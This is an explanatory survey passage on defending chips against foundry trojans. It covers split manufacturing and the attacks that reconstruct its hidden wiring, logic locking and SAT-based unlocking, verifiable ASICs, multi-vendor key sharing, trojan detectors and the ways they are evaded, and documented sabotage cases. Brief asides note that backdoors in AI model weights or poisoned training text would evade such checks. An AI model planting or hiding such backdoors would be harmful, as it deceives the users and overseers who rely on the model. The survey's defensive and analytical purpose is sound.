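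## Split manufacturing and other ways to avoid trusting one maker

Buyers can use testing and imaging to look for a trojan after the foundry could have added one. Other methods start earlier, dividing the production of a chip, or the work it does, so that no single maker knows or controls enough to do serious harm. The buyer then doesn't have to accredit the foundry, trust its records or detect its tampering. But each method depends on an assumption, usually that one particular party is honest or that two parties don't cooperate.

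### Transistors from one foundry, wiring from another

Split manufacturing takes advantage of the order in which foundries build chips. They make the transistors first and then add up to a dozen layers of wiring on top. The transistors and the lowest, finest wires need the most advanced equipment, while an older factory can make the wider wires further up. An advanced but untrusted foundry therefore makes the lower part of the chip, and a trusted foundry makes the rest:

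1. The design company lays out the whole chip under a combined set of rules that both foundries can meet.
2. Software cuts the layout horizontally at one of the wiring layers, and each foundry receives only its own part.
3. The untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, covers the wafers with a protective film and ships them.
4. The trusted foundry lines up its own masks with the unfinished wafers and adds the remaining wiring.
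5. Trusted firms package and test the chips.

The untrusted foundry sees what *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) calls a "sea of largely unconnected gates", while the trusted foundry sees the wires but not the gates they connect.

Split manufacturing makes a targeted trojan much harder to place. To build the trojan that Dorschel and colleagues designed, the attacker has to find the few cells of the privilege check. Without the upper wiring, the foundry still sees thousands of inverters and buffers, but it can't easily tell which ones belong to that check. If it swaps a few at random, it will probably break something that an ordinary factory test covers.

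The untrusted foundry can still damage chips without understanding the circuit, for example by making every transistor wear out early. It may also get hold of a finished chip, take it apart and use what it learns to sabotage the next order. The buyer still needs a trusted foundry, though it can be a less advanced one.

### IARPA's program

According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to DARPA in about 2006. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, adopted the idea and launched its Trusted Integrated Chips program in 2011.

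In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, Polla (2011) presented the plan to prospective contractors. He wanted the intelligence agencies to have the fastest chips that foreign foundries could make, with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry. The untrusted foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and the trusted one would use one to eight. The program was to last four years, starting with a 130 nm process and finishing at 22 nm.

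Polla expected the buyer to detect malicious circuits or leave them without power, since the trusted foundry would finish the wiring. Withholding power probably would not work on chips made of standard cells, which sit in rows and draw power from strips in the lowest wiring layer. A cell that the untrusted foundry adds to a row gets power from the same strips.

By October 2013 the program had produced working hardware. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013) reports that GlobalFoundries made the transistors for six design teams and IBM's Burlington plant added the wiring. Each team then put its own layer on top. Raytheon added an image sensor, Bell Labs optical components, and Stanford a new type of memory. The program was moving to 65 nm, with 28 nm planned for the following June.

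Carnegie Mellon's team had one set of test chips made partly by GlobalFoundries in Singapore and partly by IBM in Burlington, and a comparison set made entirely in Singapore. The split memory chips ran at the same speed as the comparison chips, with 75% of the area and 88% of the power use. Perez and Pagliarini attribute the savings to the split chips' better memory design, not to split manufacturing. The two versions of a second design, a digital-to-analog converter, differed by no more than the measurement error.

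Across the published demonstrations, Perez and Pagliarini found almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5%. The test chips they describe used 130 nm and 65 nm processes, much coarser than the 22 nm that IARPA wanted. The program thus showed that two foundries can build one working chip, but it left open whether the untrusted foundry could work out the missing wiring.

### How well can a gate hide?

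Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing for Obfuscation* (2013). They assumed an attacker who has the lower part of the layout and has stolen the complete circuit diagram. The attacker must still match each gate in the layout with a gate in the diagram. A chip has k-security if every gate has at least k possible matches.

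A chip might contain three identical gates, A, B and C, where A feeds B and B feeds C. If we ignore their connections to the rest of the chip, a foundry that sees both wires can identify all three gates, so k = 1. If the designer hides the wire from B to C by moving it to the upper layers, the foundry sees one connected pair and one separate gate. The pair could be either A and B, or B and C, so each gate in the layout has two possible identities and k = 2. If the designer hides both wires, the foundry sees three separate gates and k = 3.

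A foundry that has to guess among k candidate gates will pick the right one with probability 1/k. It could instead tamper with all k, but that takes k times as many changes, and each change gives testers or inspectors another chance to notice something.

The method requires extra wire. For c432, one of the smallest circuits in a standard benchmark set, Imeson and colleagues reached k = 48 by hiding every wire, which increased total wire length by 477%. This was the highest k possible for that design, because the foundry can still tell different types of gate apart. In 2019 Li and colleagues added dummy cells and dummy wires to the method. For the same circuit, they reached k = 15 with 18% more area and 180% more wire, and k = 25 with 58% more area and 295% more wire. Longer wires slow a chip, so a company that goes to an advanced foundry for speed would be reluctant to accept wires three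 or four times as long.

Perez and Pagliarini object to the assumption that the attacker has a stolen diagram. Someone leaking files from inside the design company could leak the whole layout too, and then splitting the chip would achieve nothing. This is a good objection when the aim is to stop a design from being copied, but it is less convincing for trojans. An attacker might well obtain an older diagram or the design of a licensed block without getting the final layout, so it is worth having a defence that still works against an attacker with those files.

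Their other, more serious criticism is that Imeson and colleagues did not test their protected circuits against an attack that uses the positions of the cells. k-security is defined only by how gates are connected, so two gates that look interchangeable in the diagram may be easy to tell apart if one sits right next to the circuit it serves.

### Guessing the missing wires

Layout software puts connected cells close together, because short wires make a chip faster and smaller. The positions of the cells therefore reveal a lot about the wires that the foundry can't see. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), the first published attack. Designers often divide a chip into blocks, and the attack looks for the missing wires between blocks:

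1. Pick an input whose wire is missing.
2. List the unconnected outputs of the other blocks, and the chip's own unconnected inputs.
3. Remove any candidate that would make a signal loop back on itself, since ordinary logic rarely contains such loops.
4. Connect the input to the nearest remaining candidate, and repeat until nothing is left.

This simple procedure recovered 96% of the missing connections on average. But the circuits were tiny by modern standards, ranging from six gates to about 3,500.

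Many modern designs are not divided into blocks in this way. Wang, Chen, Rajendran and colleagues therefore developed a stronger attack in *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing*, first published in 2016 and extended in 2018. They added three clues: a gate can drive only a limited load, a wire that breaks off at the cut usually points towards its destination, and a connection that would make the chip too slow is probably wrong. Their program also chooses all the connections together to find the set that best fits the clues overall. If pins are connected one at a time, matching one pin to its nearest partner can leave another with only distant ones.

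Magaña, Shi and Davoodi (2016) tried several attacks on a much larger circuit, and in 2018 Zhang and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on the positions, wiring, cell sizes and pin types of complete layouts. Perez and Pagliarini collected the results:

| Attack | Gates in circuit | Missing connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest candidate, design in blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
| Nearest candidate, undivided design | 3,513 | 42% |
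| Nearest candidate, undivided design | 94,249 | under 1% |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 3,513 | 93% |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 94,249 | 17% |
| Magaña and colleagues | about 847,000 | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 847,000 | 2.6% |

The success rate falls steeply as circuits grow, because each pin has more possible partners nearby. Magaña and colleagues cut the chip after the second wiring layer and Zhang and colleagues after the fourth, so the last two rows are not directly comparable. For cuts after the sixth layer, which are comparable, machine learning raised the rate from 0.8% to 2.1%.

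Low recovery rates offer only limited reassurance. Magaña and colleagues seldom picked out the right partner, but in up to 82% of cases they could narrow the search to an area that contained it. Zhang and colleagues did so in up to 83%, using a program that needs complete layouts to learn from. That requirement could stop an outsider, but a foundry that also makes whole chips for other customers has plenty of complete layouts.

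The attacker's goal also matters. A thief copying the chip needs nearly all the connections, while a saboteur may need only a few. Suppose a trojan depends on three particular connections, and the attacker's guesses are independent. At a recovery rate of 94%, all three guesses are right 83% of the time. At 5%, they are right about once in 8,000 attempts. But real guesses are not independent, because a chip may contain many copies of one block, and an attacker who works out one copy may be able to work out the rest. Memory is especially easy to recognize from its regular pattern. Perez and Pagliarini found no agreement on how useful a partly recovered circuit is to an attacker, and they consider the security of split manufacturing an open question.

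### Better hiding places

Defenders responded by making the positions of cells less informative. Rajendran and colleagues suggested swapping some of the pins between blocks, so that the nearest candidate for a connection is often the wrong one. They judged a reconstruction by what share of its output bits differ from those of the real circuit. The ideal is 50%, where the output is no better than random guessing (at 100%, the attacker could invert every bit). On their largest circuit, they needed 49 swaps to reach 50%, but the attack recovered 91% of the connections, compared with 94% before. An error rate of 50% would ruin a pirated copy, but a saboteur could still identify most of the wires.

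*Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) measures the leak itself. Let X be the distance between two cells, and let D record whether they are connected. The mutual information between the two is

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the distance, in bits, and H(X | D) is the uncertainty that remains once you know whether the cells are connected. If connected cells are no closer together than other cells, the difference is zero and their positions reveal nothing. Placing cells at random comes close to this, but it makes the chip much slower and larger. A cheaper method sorts the cells into groups that have no connections within them and keeps each group together, so that neighbours are never partners. For a cut after the first wiring layer, this reduced the recovery rate on a small circuit from 17% to 2%.

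The benefit shrinks when the cut is higher up. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques*, placement methods of this kind reduced the attack's success by a factor of 5.3 for a cut after the first layer, 3.2 after the second and 1.7 after the third. With a higher cut, the foundry makes more of the wiring itself, and rearranging the cells can't hide those wires.

In 2018, Patnaik and colleagues went further by giving the layout software a deliberately wrong circuit, with many connections swapped at random, and correcting it in the upper wiring. The software therefore placed cells close together according to the wrong connections. The attack recovered none of the swapped connections, and the overhead in area, power and speed was less than 10%. That result is impressive, but it comes from the small benchmark circuits and applies to attacks that existed at the time.

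*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) uses a formal proof to try to avoid this contest. The designer adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which the upper wiring supplies. The untrusted foundry has to guess the key, and with 128 independent key bits there are about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. The paper claims that its scheme is the first to be formally secure against a foundry that has only the lower layout. The proof depends on the layout containing no hints about the key.

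### Why nobody manufactures chips this way

The cut is hard to place well. A lower cut is more secure because it hides more wires from the untrusted foundry, and Carnegie Mellon's team concluded, in an abstract that SemiWiki reproduces, that a cut right after the first wiring layer is secure. But the first wiring layers are nearly as fine as the transistors, and Polla acknowledged that making them takes the same level of equipment. A trusted foundry with that equipment would have little need for the untrusted one.

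The two foundries' processes also have to fit together physically. The trusted foundry connects its first layer to the wires below through vias, and each via has to land fully on a wire. The basic condition is

w ≥ v + 2e

where w is the width of the narrowest wire in the untrusted foundry's top layer, v is the width of the trusted foundry's via, and e is the margin that the via needs on each side. If the vias are 100 nm wide and need a margin of 20 nm, the wires below must be at least 140 nm wide. The older the trusted foundry, the larger its vias, and the higher the cut has to be. Licensed blocks cause further trouble. Memories typically use four or five wiring layers, so a cut below that goes right through them, and their suppliers don't offer versions that a customer can split.

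Shipping half-finished wafers causes problems of its own. *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs*, by Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a chip whose transistors and first four wiring layers were made at one foundry and whose next four layers were made at another. At first, none of the chips worked, partly because of a cleaning and etching fault at the second foundry and partly because of the handover. The first foundry had covered its copper wires with a film only 35 nm thick. The second foundry damaged this film by laying the wafers face down on a vacuum holder to roughen their backs. Cleaning chemicals then dissolved some of the exposed copper, and the hollow wires collapsed. The first foundry switched to a film more than ten times as thick, and the second to a holder that touches only the edge of the wafer. These changes reduced the defects, but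 the engineers were still working on short circuits when they wrote the paper.

Engineers can fix such faults, but they have to do it again for each pair of foundries. That was the main objection in NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), by a working group from industry and government. Each pair is effectively a new manufacturing process, which somebody has to develop, test and supply with design blocks. The group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year on design blocks for TSMC alone. The foundries would also have to share some of their most closely guarded secrets with each other, for customers who order very few chips. The group concluded that split manufacturing would not be practical in the near future. Its work on this question was led by an engineer from Sandia, which had coordinated production for IARPA's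 program.

Three years later, Perez and Pagliarini still found that split manufacturing had no place in the commercial supply chain, and thought it unlikely to gain one while foundries compete instead of cooperating. There is no public evidence that anyone uses the method for regular production with an untrusted foundry. In July 2017, Merritt reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the Pentagon was working on several technologies to make any foundry safe for classified chips by 2019. The Pentagon later put its main effort into production records.

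The NDIA working group was more hopeful about dividing a design into separate chips. A trusted foundry could make a small chip with the sensitive functions, and a commercial foundry could make the rest, using its normal process from start to finish. If the designer can divide the secret so that neither chip reveals it, two different untrusted foundries could make them. Separate chips cost more to develop, and signals between them are slower and easier to intercept than signals inside one chip. The approach also protects secrets better than it prevents sabotage because, as the group acknowledged, the untrusted chips could still contain trojans.

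### Locks and crowded layouts

Logic locking hides the function of a circuit without a second foundry. The designer inserts extra gates, each controlled by one bit of a secret key. A simple one outputs y = x XOR k, where x is the original signal and k is the key bit. It leaves x unchanged if k is 0 and inverts it if k is 1. By adding inverters elsewhere, the designer can make either value the correct one, so the foundry can't work out the key from the gate. After manufacture, a trusted party loads the key into protected memory on the chip. Until then, the chip produces wrong outputs, and a foundry that wants to add a trojan has to work with a circuit it doesn't fully understand.

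In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms* (2015), Subramanyan, Ray and Malik broke most of the locks then in use. Their attacker has the locked design and a working chip bought on the open market. The attacker uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker then tries this input on the working chip and rules out every key that gives the wrong output, which can be a huge number of keys at once. When no such input is left, all the remaining keys make the chip behave correctly. The attack unlocked 418 of 441 circuits. In 2019, Chen and colleagues applied the same method to split manufacturing by treating the missing wires as switches and their settings as the key. They recovered a circuit with the right function in every case they tried, including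 one with 94,249 gates.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a foundry making the first batch of a new chip has no working copy to experiment on. Military chips may never reach the open market. But the foundry might get a working chip before it makes a second batch, and newer attacks use machine learning to guess bits of the key from the locked design alone. Locking therefore assumes that the foundry can't get a working chip and can't work out the key from the design.

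Designers can also try to leave the foundry no room for additions by packing the cells more tightly or filling the gaps with extra cells, especially around sensitive circuits. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* describes tests of such defences on more than 60 layouts of a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal processor. Some defences did nothing useful, and the better ones still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a given trojan. Filling every gap with cells that the foundry can't secretly remove isn't feasible, because it would leave no room for the wiring. The analog trojan A2 may need only 20 of the slots where designers place cells, and even very dense layouts have that many free. A foundry could also make space by moving cells around, although this risks timing errors and takes time it may not have. Replacing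 existing cells with different ones needs no extra space. *TroLLoc* combines a crowded layout with locking, and its designers report that it withstood machine-learning attacks on the key and attempts to insert trojans.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

The methods so far try to stop the foundry from adding a useful trojan. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes checking the chip's results instead. An untrusted foundry makes a fast chip that does the computing, and a trusted foundry makes a slow chip that checks every answer and rejects wrong ones, whatever the cause.

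This is worthwhile only if checking takes less work than computing. Matrix multiplication, also the main operation in AI models, is a good example. Multiplying two matrices A and B of size n × n in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. Suppose the fast chip claims that the product is C. The slow chip can use a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. It picks a random vector r and tests whether

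A(Br) = Cr

The test takes about 3n² multiplications, which for n = 1,000 is three million instead of a billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong anywhere, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p, which is negligible for a large prime. The fast chip can't tailor a wrong C to pass the test because it has to deliver C before it has access to r.

Wahby and colleagues used a more general protocol that works for many kinds of arithmetic. The fast chip delivers its output. The slow chip then sends it random challenges about each layer of the computation, working back from the output to the input, which the slow chip already has. If the output is wrong, the fast chip must give further wrong responses, and these will almost certainly become inconsistent before the check ends.

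The drawback is that proving an answer takes the fast chip much more work than computing it. Suppose the fast chip is g times as efficient as the slow one, the proof multiplies its work by h, and checking costs the slow chip a fraction c of what the whole computation would have cost it. The pair is cheaper than the slow chip alone if

h/g + c < 1

With g = 1,000, h = 200 and c = 0.5, the pair costs 70% as much as the slow, trusted chip alone. If the fast chip is only 200 times as efficient (g = 200), the pair costs 150% as much, and the buyer would do better to run everything on the trusted chip.

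Wahby and colleagues found roughly this with their design, Zebra, which they modelled and simulated but did not manufacture. They assumed a 350 nm trusted process and a 7 nm untrusted one. For two mathematical tasks used in cryptography and signal processing, Zebra could match or beat a trusted chip working alone, though not by much and not on small problems. They concluded that the two processes have to be more than a decade apart and that the task has to suit the protocol. Their evaluation left out the work of preparing the slow chip's queries in advance. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, a 2017 follow-up by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, included that work and found the approach worthwhile when the fast chip runs several tens of copies of the same computation at once.

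The guarantee is unusually strong, since it covers trojans of any kind, including changes in the doping that inspectors might miss. It assumes that the slow chip is honest and that the fast chip can't predict its questions. It also covers only wrong answers. The fast chip sees the data and could leak it by radio or through its power use, and it can always refuse to work. (For an AI model, a proof of this sort could show that a server ran the published weights correctly, but a backdoor in those weights would run correctly too.)

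### Chips from rival makers

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a device that protects cryptographic keys without a trusted foundry. Myst uses off-the-shelf chips and keeps a key secret as long as at least one of the chips that share it is uncompromised. The designer can buy the chips from competing companies in different countries, since such companies are unlikely to conspire.

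No chip ever holds the whole key. With three chips, each picks a random number of its own, and the key is the sum

x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ (mod q)

where q is a large prime. Take q = 101 for illustration, and let the three numbers be 60, 27 and 19. They add up to 106, so the key is 5. An attacker who controls the first two chips knows 60 and 27, but the third number could be anything from 0 to 100, and so could the key. The attacker is no better off than somebody who knows nothing.

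The chips can use the key without assembling it. To decrypt a message, each chip processes it with its own number, and the device combines the three results. Signing works in a similar way. The chips also have to commit to their choices by exchanging hashes before they reveal them. Otherwise a malicious chip could wait to see the others' contributions and choose its own to produce a result that suits the attacker. The same procedure produces safe random numbers, since a sum is unpredictable if at least one of its terms is. It would therefore defeat the trojan that Becker and colleagues designed for Intel's random number generator, if one of the other chips had an uncompromised generator.

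Mavroudis and colleagues built a device with more than a hundred commercial security chips. The extra computation slowed decryption and signing by less than 1%. The hardware costs more because every key needs several chips instead of the usual one.

If each of n chips independently has a probability p of being malicious, the probability that all of them are malicious is pⁿ. For p = 10%, it falls from one in ten with a single chip to one in a thousand with three. But chips from different companies may not be independent. Two rivals may use the same foundry or license the same block, and then a single saboteur could tamper with both companies' chips. A buyer who wants this protection has to find out who actually designed and manufactured each chip, which off-the-shelf suppliers rarely disclose.

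Adding chips also makes the device easier to disable. If all three chips must take part, any one can stop the device by not responding. Myst can share a key among several groups of chips, so another group takes over if one fails, but then a thief has more than one group to attack.

The method works well for keys because the arithmetic is exact. The chips can divide a key into random-looking parts, and anyone can check the combined signature. AI models don't have this property. A user could ask models from three rival publishers the same question and look for disagreements, but models without backdoors also disagree, and an open-ended question may have no correct answer to compare theirs with. The models also may not be independent, since rival publishers often train on the same public text, and poisoned text could put the same backdoor in all three.

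## Chips bought whole, and the record of real sabotage

Split manufacturing and logic locking both require a buyer who controls the design, and most military buyers don't, because they order finished chips from a catalogue. The exact share of chips bought this way is uncertain. Hasan and colleagues put it at 98%, citing *Semiconductors and National Defense*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS. Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*, which also draws on CSIS, reports that trusted foundries made 2% of the chips for military systems as of 2021. The 98% may therefore be all the chips that trusted foundries did not make, including custom chips from ordinary foundries.

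Catalogue chips have the advantage of many users as well as anonymity. Cohen (2007), in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, told Congress that they are harder to target than custom chips. Few people test a custom chip and few systems use it, whereas millions of civilians use the same memory chips as the armed forces. But having many users helps only if one of them could notice the trojan, and a chip whose trojan has a rare trigger behaves normally for nearly everyone.

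A company that licenses a design block is slightly better off than the buyer of a whole chip. Neither has a trojan-free version to compare against, but the company can read the block's logic, and researchers have built tools to search that logic for trojans.

### Searching for logic that hardly matters

Two such tools appeared in 2013: FANCI, from Columbia University, and VeriTrust, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Both exploit the fact that a trojan that almost never acts must contain logic that almost never matters. Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, explain them with a small circuit:

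f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2)

Suppose d1 means that a program has the necessary privilege, and d2 means that its request is valid. The unaltered circuit outputs d1 AND d2. In the altered circuit, an attacker who sets t1 and t2 to 1 no longer needs the privilege.

FANCI calculates a control value for each input, which is the share of all input combinations in which flipping that input changes the output. The circuit has four inputs, so there are 16 combinations. Flipping t1 changes the output in only two of them, so its control value is 2/16, or 0.125, and t2 has the same value. The values for d1 and d2 are 0.375 and 0.625. FANCI combines the four values, for example by taking their average of 0.3125, and flags the output if the result is below a threshold the engineer chooses.

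The difference is small here, but it grows quickly as the trigger gets longer. With 32 trigger inputs instead of two, each input would have a control value of about one in 8.6 billion. FANCI can therefore flag a trojan more easily when its trigger is rare, even though that rarity hides it from functional tests.

VeriTrust monitors the design while engineers run their usual tests in simulation. It records which combinations of inputs occur and allows the output for all others to be either 0 or 1. Then it checks whether any input has become unnecessary. If t1 and t2 are never both 1 during the tests, d1 AND d2 matches every output the circuit produced, so VeriTrust flags t1 and t2 as possible trigger inputs. Some legitimate inputs also look unnecessary when there are too few tests, so more testing reduces false alarms.

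FANCI doesn't depend on tests, so a buyer can use it without trusting the engineers who ran them. But an attacker can run it too, and keep adjusting the trojan until FANCI no longer flags it.

Both tools detected every trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. For *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) then invited other research groups to hide backdoors from FANCI. FANCI detected every stealthy backdoor. It often missed backdoors that acted frequently, but ordinary testing has a good chance of catching those, so they recommended using FANCI alongside ordinary testing.

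FANCI's good record lasted until November 2014, when Zhang and colleagues, who had also worked on VeriTrust, presented DeTrust. This method redesigns a trojan's trigger so that FANCI and VeriTrust both classify it as normal logic, and it leaves the payload unchanged. They demonstrated it on a processor, where the trojan also passed functional tests. They proposed extensions to both tools that make the attacker's job harder, but these need a lot of computing and don't solve the problem. An earlier tool, which looked for circuits that stayed unused during testing, had failed in the same way. A perfect score on Trust-Hub therefore shows that a tool can find trojans that weren't designed to evade it.

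Fern (2017) describes a gap that a better search for triggers would not close. Engineers rarely specify everything a chip does. They may not say what the wires of a data bus should carry when the bus is idle, or what belongs in the unused part of a register. Verification checks specified behaviour, and even that takes more than 70% of hardware development resources by one estimate that Fern cites. A trojan that sends out a secret key over an idle bus would violate no specification, so no test would count it as an error. (Language models are an extreme case, because nobody has specified the right output for most prompts.)

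More recent tools use machine learning to recognise the gates that belong to a trojan. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) re-examines an early detector of this kind by Hasegawa and colleagues. The detector found 82.6% of the trojan elements but also flagged about half of the clean ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms were false. A newer technique reduces the share of false alarms to 52%.

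Results on benchmarks may also be too optimistic. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) groups circuits by the original design they came from, so that a detector cannot train on one variant of a design and be tested on another. Even then, the circuits may share library cells or repeated blocks, and a detector could learn to recognise those instead of the trojans. For large designs, Popryho and colleagues note that programs often have to divide the circuit to fit it into memory, which can separate a rare trigger from its payload.

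### Examining a finished chip without a reference

FANCI needs a description of the logic, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. The buyer could try to recover it by stripping the chip's layers and photographing them. Without a layout, analysts may have to work out from the images what each type of cell looks like before they can identify any cells. Karadağ and colleagues found that image-recognition software trained on one chip often does badly on another, and that people will still have to correct its output by hand.

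Even a perfect reconstruction is a huge network of unlabelled gates, and somebody still has to work out what they do. According to *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware*, pattern matching identifies standard modules fairly easily, but the main obstacle is the control logic, which directs the rest of the chip. The control logic includes circuits an attacker would want to alter, such as privilege checks.

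In 2010, DARPA started a program called Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits. Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* reports that the agency wanted to derive a chip's function and "determine unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it. The University of Southern California received $6.6 million in 2011 and $8.4 million in 2012 to supply test chips and design files. The aim was ambitious because a reconstructed circuit can show that a chip accepts an undocumented command, but not whether the designer added the command for spying or for repairs.

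Hasan and colleagues avoid taking the chip apart. Their method, COVERT, uses the fact that processors with the same instruction set have to handle many of the same unusual situations, whoever designed them. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set as the suspect chip.
2. The tester simulates ordinary programs on it and lists the internal signals that rarely take one of their two values.
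3. Software traces each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it, and a language model describes the situation in words, such as a misaligned memory access.
4. The language model writes a short program to produce that situation. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
5. The tester runs the finished programs on the suspect chip.

Hasan and colleagues wrote their tests using one open-source processor and tried them on two others. They counted a signal as rare if one of its values appeared at most 5% of the time. The tests activated 253 of 304 rare signals, or 83%, on the processor with the same instruction set, and 86 of 101 on a simpler processor with a related instruction set. When a trigger required several rare events together, the success rate ranged from about 60% in the unit that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the arithmetic unit.

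These results are promising because the tests were written without using the target's design. But both targets were open-source processors in simulation, so the researchers could look inside and count activated signals, which the buyer of a real chip can't do. As with MERO, a tester may activate a trigger without noticing the payload. The 5% threshold is stricter than MERO's 20%, but it still includes events too common for a careful attacker to use. A trigger activated by one particular 64-bit value doesn't correspond to an unusual situation in the processor, so knowing how another processor works would not help anyone guess it.

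### Who has sabotaged hardware

If nobody can reliably check an off-the-shelf chip, buyers need to know how likely sabotage is. The public cases vary greatly in how good the evidence is and in who did the tampering.

The best-known case inside a chip is the ProASIC3, an FPGA sold for military use. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported that it contained an undocumented key. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could use the key to extract the chip's entire configuration and to read or change sensitive information. The maker said the key was for failure analysis, or finding out why a chip has stopped working. Zhang and colleagues reply that an undocumented way in is a backdoor by the dictionary definition. There is good evidence that the key exists, since the maker explained it instead of denying it, but no proof of malicious intent. The maker's explanation also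 implies that its own designers, not a foundry, added the key.

The Defense Science Board's report on supply chains (2017) names three confirmed commercial cases. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The network equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its products. The chip company FTDI used a Windows driver update to disable equipment that contained clones of its chips. All three cases involved software, and Volkswagen and FTDI acted on products they had designed or drivers they controlled.

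The strongest case of sabotage by a maker's owner is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies made sure many of the machines used weak encryption so that they could read customers' messages. The reporters had an internal CIA history, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that Swiss intelligence had known about the agencies' role since 1993. The weakness was part of the design, not something a factory had added. For a user of open-weight models, this is a more relevant precedent than a dishonest foundry.

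Israel took a similar approach in 2024, when its intelligence service used front companies to sell Hezbollah pagers containing hidden explosives. Hasan and colleagues cite a paper on that attack as evidence of a growing threat from hardware trojans. But the danger came from the explosives, not an altered chip, so the attack is better evidence that a state will secretly become a supplier.

Others have tampered with equipment after it left the maker. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe agency staff intercepting parcels of network equipment, adding implants and sending the parcels on to the customer. This evidence is strong because it comes from the agency itself.

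The evidence for Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 story about Supermicro is much weaker. Citing anonymous sources, the magazine reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards during production for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, but it has never produced one of the altered boards. Even if the story is true, the tampering happened at a circuit-board factory, not a chip foundry.

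A rumour about sabotaged Syrian radar has even less evidence to support it. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without any effective response from Syrian air defences. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, reported speculation that chips in the radar contained a hidden off switch. Nobody has publicly identified the chip or its maker, and jamming or an attack on the air-defence network could have had the same effect.

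Counterfeit parts, by contrast, are well documented. Cohen describes the indictment of Panther Electronics, a Florida company accused of selling more than 400 microcircuits and connectors for F-14, F-15 and B-1 aircraft. Defense Department tests of a random sample found that about 20% of the parts were counterfeit or did not meet the specification. Old weapons are especially vulnerable to counterfeits. According to the 2017 Defense Science Board report, about 70% of a weapon's electronics are obsolete or out of production before it enters service, which may force the department to buy from distributors whose parts are hard to trace.

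Counterfeiters usually want money, but Cohen finds the cases alarming because a saboteur could get a tampered chip into a weapon by the same route, and no malfunction would expose a well-made one. The argument about opportunity is sound, since dealers who relabel old chips have shown that bad parts can get in. But the Defense Science Board points out that a saboteur must also learn about the target, design a malicious part and activate it later, and the counterfeit cases are not evidence of those steps.

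### China and the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sold in China, and to provide documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to include tracking and location functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

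Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In a blog post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also have no kill switches, and that adding one would help hackers. The company had a strong commercial reason to say so. It had just received permission to resume H20 sales after US restrictions that it expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

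The regulator's first reason is evidence of what some American politicians wanted, not of what the H20 contained. The second would be serious if somebody had demonstrated the functions on an H20, but the regulator's statement described no such test. The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence or a conclusion since. Nvidia's denial is equally hard for outsiders to verify.

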